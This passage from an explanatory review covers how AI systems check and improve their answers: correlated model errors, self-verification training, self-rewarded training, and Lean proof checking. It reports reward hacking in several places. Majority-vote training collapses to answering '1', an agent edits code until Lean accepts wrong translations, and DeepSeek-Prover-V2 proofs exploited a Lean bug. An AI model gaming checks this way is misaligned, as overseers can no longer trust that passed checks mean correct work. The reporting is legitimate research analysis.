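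Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Mistakes in the answer key may account for part of the pattern, because two good models will agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong.

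Such agreement weakens the common safeguard of accepting an answer only if two models give it. Suppose each model is wrong on 20% of questions. If their errors were unrelated and fell at random on three wrong options, about 2% of the accepted answers would be wrong. If instead both models are wrong on 12% of questions, and give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, about 9% of the accepted answers are wrong. Requiring agreement still removes more than half of the errors, but users may trust the remaining errors more because two models agreed on them.

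Models also make similar errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (May 2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among human forecasters. At the average correlation of 0.77, the mean of three models' forecasts is about as informative as 1.2 independent forecasts. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an unexpected event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. The models tested are also no longer the newest.

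### What cross-checking leaves unresolved

Some systems divide a task among many agents that check parts of one another's work. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, June 2026) analyzes when this succeeds, starting with the simplest case, in which all agents answer the same question. If the agents err independently and each does a little better than chance, the probability that a majority vote is wrong falls exponentially towards zero as agents are added, and it hardly matters which agents communicate with each other.

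The arrangement of checks matters in a proof or a program, which has many parts that depend on one another. In the model that Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik propose, each part is either correct or incorrect, and each check covers a few parts. If a check of three proof steps passes, all three are correct. If it fails, at least one is wrong, but the failure shows which one only when the other two are already known to be correct. Once one step is settled, a check that covers it can settle another, and results spread this way through the network of steps and checks.

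Information can go missing when an agent abstains, a check gives no result (for instance because it runs out of time), or a message between agents gets lost. The paper derives the share of parts that remain unresolved in a very large network, and thresholds for recovery. In smaller networks, a group of parts can remain stuck because every check that could settle one of them depends on another unsettled part of the same group. Further rounds of discussion then change nothing. Adding a check that links the group to settled parts can unblock it.

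In this theory, the only failures that remain are unanswered questions, because the model assumes that every result an agent delivers is correct. That assumption suits a sound check, such as a proof checker. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik state that their theory does not cover confident mistakes, correlated failures, or faulty programs that pass every test. If the checkers are language models that share a false belief, they can mark a wrong part as settled, and the network will use it to settle other parts.

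## Training models to check and improve themselves

Training changes the model itself, whereas a system has to repeat review and voting for every question. Most recent methods use reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program gives each attempt a reward, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely.

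The source of the reward matters most. Some methods compare each attempt with a known answer, so a mistake earns no reward even if the model makes it every time. Other methods use the model's judgment, such as its assessment of a solution or the agreement among its answers. This takes fewer resources and also works on problems that nobody has solved, but it can reward a mistake simply because the model makes it often.

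### Learning to revise and check against known answers

SCoRe, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, is an early example of training a model to revise. The model answers a mathematics problem, receives a standard request to look for mistakes, and answers again. A program compares both answers with the known correct answer.

Rewarding both answers equally doesn't teach revision, because the model can collect both rewards by giving its best answer at once and repeating it. SCoRe therefore begins with a phase that rewards only the second answer and keeps the first close to what the untrained model would give. The next phase rewards both answers and adds a bonus, scaled by a constant α:

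bonus = α × (reward for the second answer − reward for the first)

The model gets a bonus for correcting a mistake and an equal penalty for changing a right answer to a wrong one. The researchers tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, a set of competition math problems. The harm and recovery rates below are calculated from their counts of changed answers.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
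| First answer correct | 52.6% | 60.0% |
| Second answer correct | 41.4% | 64.4% |
| Harm rate | 30.0% | 2.3% |
| Recovery rate | 9.7% | 14.5% |

Training raised the recovery rate by about half and cut the harm rate by more than 90%, so the model mainly learned to leave right answers alone. The break-even accuracy, above which revision does more harm than good, rose from 24% to 86%. This is unaided self-correction because the model sees no answer key when it revises, but people had to supply the answers for training.

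DeepSeekMath-V2, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in November 2025, learned to write mathematical proofs with a trained verifier, because a proof has no final answer that a program could compare with an answer key. Experts graded proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and DeepSeek trained the verifier to list each proof's flaws and predict its grade. A verifier can predict a low grade correctly while inventing the flaws, so a second checker assessed whether the flaws existed. The checker's quality score for the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

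DeepSeek then trained the proof writer to submit each proof with an assessment of it. About three quarters of the reward depended on the proof's grade and one quarter on the accuracy of the assessment. Admitting a flaw therefore earned a higher reward than hiding it, and repairing the flaw before submission earned the highest. In the later rounds, many automatic checks of each proof replaced the human graders. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students. It used a great deal of computation to generate, check and refine many proofs per problem, so these scores do not show how much learning to self-assess helped. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) classes the method as human-grounded, because its standard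 of a good proof comes from people's judgments.

A model can also improve at solving problems when its training rewards only checking. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen models answer each mathematics problem eight times. A program marked each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the known answer. The researchers dropped problems that a model had failed all eight times. They then selected equal numbers of right and wrong answers so that a model could not do well by always giving the same verdict. The model judged these answers and earned a reward for each correct verdict. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests after 1,000 training steps.

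| Model | Rewarded for answers | Rewarded for checking | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 40.3% |

Training on checking alone gave about the same accuracy as training on answers, and the solutions were shorter. The largest model used 1,152 tokens per problem instead of 4,458. After training on checking, it also recovered more often when its reasoning began with mistakes inserted by GPT-4.1.

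Chen and colleagues argue that learning to check improves a model's answers, but learning to answer does not improve its checking. Their data support this only for the smaller models. When the models judged another model's solutions, training on answers raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 45.6% to 46.0%, while training on checking raised it to 62.3%. The 7-billion-parameter model gained nearly as much from training on answers (64.5% to 68.8%) as from training on checking (64.5% to 69.5%). The experiments tested only mathematics and included no large models.

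### The generation-verification gap

If nobody knows the right answers, a model can improve only by picking out its better attempts. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, formalized this idea. The model produces many answers to a question, judges each one, and gives more weight to those it judges favorably:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × weight from the model's judgment

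The *generation-verification gap* is the accuracy of the reweighted answers minus the accuracy of the original ones. In the earlier filter example, a single check raised accuracy from 80% to 92.7%, so the gap is 12.7 percentage points. If the check had passed right and wrong answers equally often, the gap would have been zero. Majority voting also selects among a model's answers, and it produces a gap when the most common answer is right more often than a single attempt.

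The developer then trains the model on the accepted answers, so that it gives such answers without a filter. This adds no new facts. All of the improvement comes from the gap between how well the model judges answers and how well it produces them. Accuracy rises by about the size of that gap, minus whatever the training fails to reproduce.

How much a model gains by selecting among its own answers depends on the task. On 4-by-4 sudoku puzzles, where checking is much easier than solving, Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles unaided and gained 17 points through selection. The three smaller Qwen-2 models gained almost nothing, because checking a sudoku still requires some reasoning. On trivia questions, the largest model answered 41% correctly, but all four models gained less than one point, since a model that doesn't know an answer usually can't recognize it either.

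If the check in the filter example kept its quality, a second round of training would bring accuracy to 97.6% and a third to 99.2%. Real models stop improving much earlier. Song and colleagues repeated the cycle on school mathematics with four Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and the larger models did not keep improving for longer than the smaller ones. In the two smallest models, part of the first round's gain came from learning the required answer format. Each round removes errors the check can catch, so the remaining errors are increasingly ones it misses.

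The answers also became less varied. In tests of the 7-billion-parameter model, pass@k, the share of questions with at least one correct answer in k attempts, rose over the rounds for small k but fell for large k. The model gave its usual right answers more often but stopped giving some rare ones. The researchers suggest that it could not recognize the rare answers as correct and settled on wrong ones instead.

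### Recognizing a fact without being able to recall it

In *The Future of Facts* (May 2026), Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre found that models can often confirm facts they cannot produce, which appears to contradict the result on trivia. They invented 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for a fictional disease, and trained eight open models on paraphrases of them. The models could verify a fact earlier in training than they could state it. After further training on unrelated facts, their ability to state the invented ones collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly.

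They found the same pattern in leading models of early 2026. For basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time. It accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected an incorrect one 88% of the time. Suppose two people disagree about a score, one of them is right, and each asks the model to confirm their version. If the two verdicts are independent, the model confirms only the right version 70% of the time and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time. More reasoning made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both correct and incorrect statements, and did not close the gap.

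The wrong answers in the two studies came from different sources. Davidson and colleagues mostly gave the models candidates from elsewhere, such as a false score, which resembles a user asking whether a claim is true. Song and colleagues had the models judge their own answers. A model already assigns a high probability to its own wrong answer, so that answer is harder to reject. The trivia result is therefore the better guide to self-training, where the model judges only its own attempts. The 2026 study supports using a model to check claims from another source.

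Davidson and colleagues also trained the models on changed facts. The models then gave the new answer but confirmed both the new and the old one. The training text contained no statement that the old answer was now false. Such a model would be a poor judge for training on current facts because it would also approve outdated answers.

### Training on the majority answer

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest test of whether a model can improve without outside labels. Its method, Self-Rewarded Training, has no answer key and instead treats the model's most common answer to each question as correct.

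1. The software selects 16 mathematics problems, and the model attempts each one 32 times.
2. A program extracts the final answers and takes the most common one as the label for that problem.
3. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The software compares each reward with the average of the other 31 and adjusts the parameters accordingly.

Suppose 20 of the 32 attempts give 12, seven give 15, and five give other numbers. Each attempt that gave 12 scores 1, compared with an average of 19/31 for the other attempts, a difference of +0.39. Each of the remaining attempts scores 0, compared with an average of 20/31, a difference of −0.65. The update makes 12 more likely and every other answer less likely, even if the right answer is 15. If all 32 attempts agree, every difference is zero and the problem no longer changes the model.

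The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems and tested it on contest problems outside those sets. At its best, the trained model was about twice as accurate as the original. With two of the three training sets, its peak accuracy matched that of a model trained on the true answers.

This early success, matching true-answer training for a few hundred steps, doesn't prove that the votes taught the model which answers are right. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which random or even incorrect rewards sometimes raised scores as much as true answers did. Apparently, reinforcement learning can bring out skills that a model acquired in its original training, largely regardless of whether the labels are correct.

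On DAPO, the third and hardest set (about 17,400 problems), accuracy on the test problems peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. A model trained on true answers kept improving past that point. The reward for agreement jumped just as accuracy fell. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every problem with incoherent text followed by the final answer "1".

### Why a single answer earns full marks

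The collapsed model had found a perfect solution to the task that the reward defined. With many attempts per problem, the average reward for agreement is close to

average over problems of the probability of the most common answer

The formula does not mention the right answer. The table compares this reward with the one that an answer key would give.

| What the model does | Reward for agreement | Reward for true answers |
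|---|---|---|
| Right 60% of the time on every problem, with scattered mistakes | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Always right | 1 | 1 |
| One fixed answer per problem, right on 70% of them | 1 | 0.70 |
| Answers "1" to every problem | 1 | Share of problems whose answer is 1 |

When the most common answer is also the right one, rewarding agreement trains the model in the same direction as rewarding correctness, which explains the early gains. But to earn the full reward by solving the problems, the model has to reach the right answer to every problem every time. It can earn the same reward by ignoring the problem and always writing "1", which is a much simpler rule. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a model adopts the simpler rule sooner when the problems are hard, because learning to solve them is then more difficult.

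*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a collapse that left the reasoning intact. A model trained on its own majority votes worked through a nested fraction, correctly added 109 and 33 to get 142, and then gave 0 as its final answer. The reward depended only on the final answer, so the model could change that answer without changing the calculation.

Collapse occurs in more than one model and subject. In April 2026, Rahman and colleagues reported testing the same kind of reward on mathematics and science problems. Only models with extra mathematical training improved. Qwen2.5-3B gained at first on science questions, then collapsed after 500 steps as its answers converged on a single output. Another reward, based on how confident the model was in its own text, led to collapse in every setting.

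### Safeguards and their limits

The simplest safeguard is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO problems with their true answers and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other tests peaked at nearly the same step, so a small set of true answers was enough to show when to stop. They also trained on only the easiest third of the problems, judging ease by how strongly the original model's answers to each problem agreed with one another. The model then did not collapse within three passes through the data, and it performed about as well as a model trained on true answers to all the problems.

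Another option is to take the majority answers from the original model once and keep them fixed as labels. This also made training stable and gave similar accuracy, which suggests that much of the danger comes from letting the labels change with the model. If the model starts to answer "1" slightly more often, "1" becomes the majority answer on more problems, and training then rewards the model for giving it even more often. Fixed labels prevent this, although the model still learns any mistakes they contain.

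An experiment by Rahman and colleagues supports this explanation. They replaced some of the true answers used as labels with the model's most common wrong answer and kept them fixed. On mathematics and science, Qwen models kept most of their gains even when 70% of the labels were wrong. Llama models did worse once half were wrong. Even many unchanging errors did less damage to the Qwen models than labels that shifted as the model drifted.

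Zhang and colleagues tried two less rigid safeguards. In the first, the model answers a problem and a reworded version of it, and the majority answer to each becomes the label for the other. In the second, the labels come from a teacher, which is a slowly updated copy of the model. Training with the first safeguard was stable on one dataset but still collapsed on DAPO. Rewording cannot rule out the shortcut, because a model that always answers "1" gives the same answer to both versions.

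The teacher remained stable on both sets. The table gives its results for Qwen3-8B after training on DAPO, in percent correct.

| Training | MATH-500 | AMC contests | AIME 2024 contest | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 20.9 | 3.8 | 27.8 |
| Majority vote | 78.6 | 50.0 | 11.3 | 91.7 |
| Slow teacher | 80.6 | 54.4 | 16.4 | 94.0 |
| True answers | 86.6 | 61.8 | 24.6 | 87.2 |

The teacher did better than plain majority voting on every test, but true answers were clearly better than both on the three harder ones. On GSM8K, the school mathematics set, both methods without an answer key did better than true answers. However, the starting score of 28% on GSM8K is implausibly low for a model that solves 72% of the much harder MATH-500 problems, so much of the gain probably comes from learning to present answers in the expected form.

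It is also unclear how long the stability lasts. The published training curves cover about 300 steps, and by the end the teacher moves only about 0.01% of the way towards the model at each step. At that rate, it would need thousands of steps to move halfway towards a changed model. The experiment shows that a slow teacher delays collapse beyond the length of a normal run, but not that it prevents collapse.

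Newer methods check the votes for signs of error. According to Yang and colleagues, SCRL discards labels when agreement is doubtful, SCOPE also uses the model's confidence in each step, and TTRL-Guard intervenes when a correct answer is about to disappear from the votes. All three can reduce errors that show up as weak or shifting agreement. But because they still depend on the model's own answers, they cannot detect a wrong answer that the model has given consistently from the start.

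### New ability or a sharper version of the old one

Researchers disagree about whether such training gives a model new abilities or only raises the probability of answers it could already give. The second view is called *sharpening*, a term from a 2025 paper by Audrey Huang and colleagues. The argument for it rests mainly on the reweighting formula, which multiplies each answer's old probability by a weight. This can make a rare answer common, but an answer with zero probability stays at zero however favorably the model would judge it.

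The best-known evidence comes from training models against known answers. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), by Yang Yue and colleagues, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when each had dozens or hundreds. The researchers concluded that training had made the models more efficient at finding solutions they could already reach, but had narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

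One objection is that pass@k counts lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random has a 63% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,000 attempts. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, as judged by another model. By that measure, the trained models stayed ahead of the original models even with many attempts. But guessing does not explain all of the original models' correct answers. Yue and colleagues read solutions to some of the hardest problems themselves and found that the original model produced at least one sound solution for most of these problems.

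Another reply is that the training runs were too short and covered too few kinds of task. In ProRL, a 2025 project, researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. The trained model regularly solved some logic puzzles that the original model had failed at every attempt. This is the strongest evidence against the view that reinforcement learning can only make a model more likely to give answers it could already produce.

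The 2026 results give some support to both sides. Rahman and colleagues found that training raised both average accuracy and pass@16, but Yue and colleagues had found that the original models outperformed the trained ones only when given more attempts than that. The smallest models failed all 16 attempts on a set of graph problems, which left nothing to reward, so the researchers excluded them. They conclude that what a model learned earlier largely determines whether reinforcement learning will succeed. Llama-3.2-3B gained little from majority-vote rewards until they had trained it on written-out reasoning. Further training on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text increased the gains.

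Part of the dispute comes from treating a problem as a single unit. Suppose a solution requires 20 correct decisions and the model gets each right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in a million attempts, so a test with 1,000 attempts will almost certainly produce no correct solution. If practice on easier problems raises its accuracy on each decision to 95%, the model will solve the hard problem 36% of the time. Sharpening steps that the model could already get right can therefore give it what is, for practical purposes, a new ability to solve the whole problem.

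The evidence for sharpening is stronger when a model trains on its own judgments. Song and colleagues found the same loss of rare correct answers as Yue and colleagues, and this training has no independent check on correctness to restore them. Sharpening also fits the finding that the gains end after a few rounds.

### Why sharpening still matters for reliability

If a model gives the right answer in only one attempt out of fifty, a user who asks once will rarely see it. Training that makes the right answer the usual one lowers the error rate, even if the model has learned nothing new. How much the training helps depends on which answer it favors.

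In the voting example, a model answers 100 questions. It is right 80% of the time on 70 of them and 40% of the time on the other 30, and whenever it gets a particular question wrong, it gives the same wrong answer. The table compares this model with two ideally trained versions, one that always gives the original's majority answer and one that always gives the right answer.

| | Original model | Majority answer every time | Right answer every time |
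|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68% | 70% | 100% |
| pass^4 | 29% | 70% | 100% |
| pass@4 | 96% | 70% | 100% |

Both results are pure sharpening, since the right answer to every question was already among those the model gave. Training with an answer key can favor the right answer even where it is in the minority. Training on majority votes barely changes the error rate, but pass^4 more than doubles because the model now gets the same 30 questions wrong every time and the rest right every time. If the wrong answers on those 30 questions were scattered instead, the right answer would win the votes there too, and both kinds of training would lead to 100% accuracy.

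Training a real model on votes can come close to the middle column. Shafayat and colleagues also used their method to train a model directly on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME contest, without the answers. The model settled on one answer to nearly every problem and then stopped changing, because attempts that all agree earn the same reward. Its accuracy stayed high, and a single reply was slightly more accurate than a 32-answer vote by the original model while taking a fraction of the computation. But asking the model again no longer revealed which answers were doubtful.

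## Checks by tests, proof checkers and other outside tools

An outside tool can expose a wrong answer even if a model has learned to give it every time. A compiler, a test suite or a proof checker checks the answer itself by rules that do not come from the model's training, so it need not share the model's mistakes.

A tool that is independent of the model can still make errors. A verifier is *sound* if it accepts no wrong answers and *complete* if it accepts every answer that meets the specification. An unsound verifier lets wrong answers through, while an incomplete one only rejects some right answers. A model judging its own work can make both kinds of error.

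### Retrying until the check accepts

Take a question that a model answers correctly with probability p on each independent attempt, and a verifier that is both sound and complete. The software checks every answer and asks again after each rejection. Its chance of success is then pass@k for that question:

P(verified answer within k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The verifier picks out the right answer, so the user actually receives it.

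| Chance of a right answer per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a model has no chance of producing a correct answer, more attempts don't help, because a verifier can only select among the answers it is given. The question then stays unanswered, which is usually better than a wrong answer.

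Training that makes a model more consistent can therefore make it less useful to a system that checks its answers. In the earlier example of training on majority votes, the original model had a 40% chance of being right on each of 30 hard questions. With a sound and complete verifier, ten attempts at each question would solve 99.4% of them. After ideal training on the majority answers, the model would give the same wrong answer to a question every time, and the verifier would reject every attempt.

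A sound verifier accepts no wrong answers, even if it is incomplete and rejects some right ones. If it accepts a right answer with probability c, the formula holds with p × c in place of p, so the system needs more attempts.

### How a proof checker works

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is the most popular software for this among mathematicians. A user writes a statement and a proof in Lean's language, and Lean turns the proof into elementary steps. Each step must follow by a fixed rule from axioms, definitions or results already proved.

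Only a small part of Lean, the kernel, determines whether a proof is accepted. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes it as the trusted component that every proof has to pass. If the kernel is correct, bugs in the rest of Lean, including the part that helps users write proofs, can't cause a false proof to be accepted. Mistakes by the proof's author can't either, so the number of times a language model failed before producing an accepted proof doesn't affect whether that proof is valid.

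A checker also lets a model retry a bad step in a long argument before it spoils the whole proof. Models have used this to produce proofs far longer than people could write. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and runs to some 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic produced 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

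### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he found with Anthropic's model Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean.

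The next day, the developers and users of Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they checked. It follows four criteria from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post published eight days before the proof.

| Question | What the communities checked |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement the Riemann hypothesis? | It is the version already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
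| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof file |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent programs compared the proved theorem with a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof |

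The formal statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, while Lean gives every function a value everywhere. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described this statement 20 months before the proof appeared, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.

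The comparison with a separate file addresses a different risk, that code in some obscure part of a project this large could redefine a term, so that a theorem with the expected name is proved but doesn't mean what it should. The checkers also worked on an export of the proof that could not run code, so code hidden in the source files could not interfere with them.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT recorded the checks as they finished. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. The axiom check matters because anyone can "prove" a statement in Lean by declaring it as an axiom. A second kernel, nanoda, written independently in Rust, accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes. A third, con-leche, did so in just over three minutes.

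Older versions of con-leche and its sister program con-ron found no error in the proof but declined it because they did not support one kind of definition in it. A sound but incomplete verifier should decline what it cannot handle. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a further check at the University of Waterloo that recompiled the proof, listed its axioms again and reran Lean's kernel and nanoda, again without errors.

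The Lean proof shows that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but mathematicians still have to work out why. Rubinstein is writing a guide to the proof in ordinary mathematical language, with the help of several models. The 265-page draft of November 22 reduces the hypothesis to 13 other claims, none of which the draft itself proves in full.

### When the formal statement has the wrong meaning

A proof checker's kernel guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what its author meant. Xena's post attempts to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as the claim that no natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. The statement looks right and compiles, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

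That mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system. Errors that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. If a translator drops half the conclusion or writes contradictory assumptions, a model may quickly find a valid proof of something worthless. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports an example from CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. One theorem's assumptions could never all be true, so any conclusion followed from them.

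Automatic checks on five widely used sets of Lean problems and their later versions, about 10,000 problems in all, raised 4,833 warnings. For 398 of these, a computer could confirm the defect, for example by finding a counterexample. Neither figure is an error rate, because many of the sets are copies of one another and a warning can be a false alarm. Some defects come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and division by zero gives zero. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) reports that misunderstandings about how Lean represents numbers and operations made up 35% of such errors, or 103 cases, in its collection of unsolved problems.

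Human review misses many of these errors. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people translated and reviewed 50 theorems from a leading journal, then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol look for mistakes. The models found errors in 11 translations. In seven other cases, they found that the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

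The most informative measurements of models' own translations come from Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*. They had eight systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, and accepted a translation if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged it faithful. For every system, the share of translations that compiled was higher than the share accepted, by between 1.3 and 29.5 percentage points.

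The gap between compiling and having the right meaning was widest for an agent that could run Lean and repair its code after an error message. It compiled 198 of the 227 statements, but the judges rejected 67 of those. Human reviewers confirmed 54 of the rejections, so at least 27% of the statements that compiled had the wrong meaning. Lean's error messages accounted for most of the agent's gain in compiling, but nearly half of the extra translations that compiled because of them failed the test of meaning. The agent corrected its work until Lean accepted it, but Lean doesn't check whether a translation keeps the meaning of the original.

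Newer models do far better. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, accepted 83% of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and by Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of its own when it translated without tools. A closer review found only 4 real errors among the 54 translations it rejected from the newer models. That result is less certain than it looks because Claude Opus 5.5 did part of the review, including some of its own work, and because the review covered only rejected translations. In audits of two older systems, about 4% of the accepted translations were also wrong.

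*Magenta* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model judged 67% of the formal statements that compiled to be unfaithful translations of the 30 problems in the 2026 AIME mathematics contest. People did not confirm these rejections, and Zhang and colleagues found that such judges also reject some faithful translations.

How much a checked proof establishes therefore depends on the length of the statement and its definitions, not on the length of the proof. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in a couple of lines on top of a library that people have examined for years. Stating the classification of finite simple groups, for which the company Axiom announced a formal proof in 2026, takes about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's post says its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of these definitions carefully, and considered the existence of the proof the best evidence that they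 were right.

People also read more into "checked in Lean" than the code supports. OpenAI published 290 results with Lean code in October 2026. By Xena's count, the code for about 38 of them does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to settle an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but the theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the same paper.

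Even a correct formal proof may leave the written argument unchecked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow does not match the proof in the paper. A model translating a faulty argument into Lean can repair or replace it, because Lean does not check that the formal proof matches the written one. If the theorem is stated correctly in Lean, it is still true, but readers cannot rely on the Lean proof to show that the paper's method works.

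### Bugs in the checker itself

Proof checkers can have bugs. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. He had produced it with AI, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions. A proof could use this gap to establish a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Lean's developers fixed the kernel an hour after they received a small example of the bug.

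The false proof had also passed nanoda, because Kumar had used a week-old version with an unrelated bug of its own. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubted that independent checkers were worth the trouble, and knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. However, the postmortem, which appeared two days later, reports that an OpenAI system had meanwhile found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. Independent checkers do seem to help, but only if users keep them up to date.

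Lean's developers responded by proving properties of the checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a checker called con-leche. Under close human supervision, Claude wrote con-leche and a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, which assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent. A bug in the compiler, or in other software that con-leche runs on, could still change its behavior. The developers therefore made a second version, con-ron, in another language, because the same bug is unlikely to occur in both sets of tools.

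Claude thus wrote both the Riemann proof and one of the programs that checked it. This is less circular than asking a model to review its own answer, because other software verified the proof that the checker is correct, and kernels that Claude did not write also accepted the Riemann proof.

Breitner, who led the work on con-leche, had not seen any AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being told to. But training can lead a model to rely on such a bug without any intent to exploit it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug in older versions of Lean that let a command report success without a proper proof. At least three published solutions by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained with rewards from Lean, depended on this bug. A flaw that affects one proof in a million is negligible for human authors, but a model that makes millions of attempts may find it, and training will then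 reward the model for using it.

### Retrying against imperfect tests

Most software has no formal specification. Programmers instead run it on sample inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. This leaves all other inputs unchecked, so an incorrect program can pass every test. Mistakes that break unwritten rules are especially likely to go undetected. For example, a program that charges a customer twice may run without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such mistakes rarely trigger the failures that automatic tools detect.

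If a check sometimes passes wrong answers, retrying until an answer passes will sometimes return a wrong one, however many attempts are allowed. Suppose that tests pass every correct program and 2% of wrong ones, and that the system returns the first program that passes. If the model writes a correct program 10% of the time, 85% of the returned programs are correct. If it does so 1% of the time, 34% are correct, and at 0.1%, only 5% are. With enough attempts, the system nearly always returns a program, but on hard problems that program is usually wrong.

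In 2024, Benedikt Stroebl, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found that on two popular sets of programming tasks, weaker models produced more programs that passed the ordinary tests but failed more thorough ones. Resampling a weak model therefore could not always match the accuracy of a single attempt by a strong one, however much computation it used.

*When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of deciding when small programming models should try again. Three models of 1.3 to 3 billion parameters could retry up to five times. Retrying when a signal from inside the model suggested uncertainty mostly lowered accuracy, by 3 to 10 percentage points. Retrying until the program passed all the tests raised accuracy by 6 to 26 points. The weakest model went from 61% to 87% on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks.

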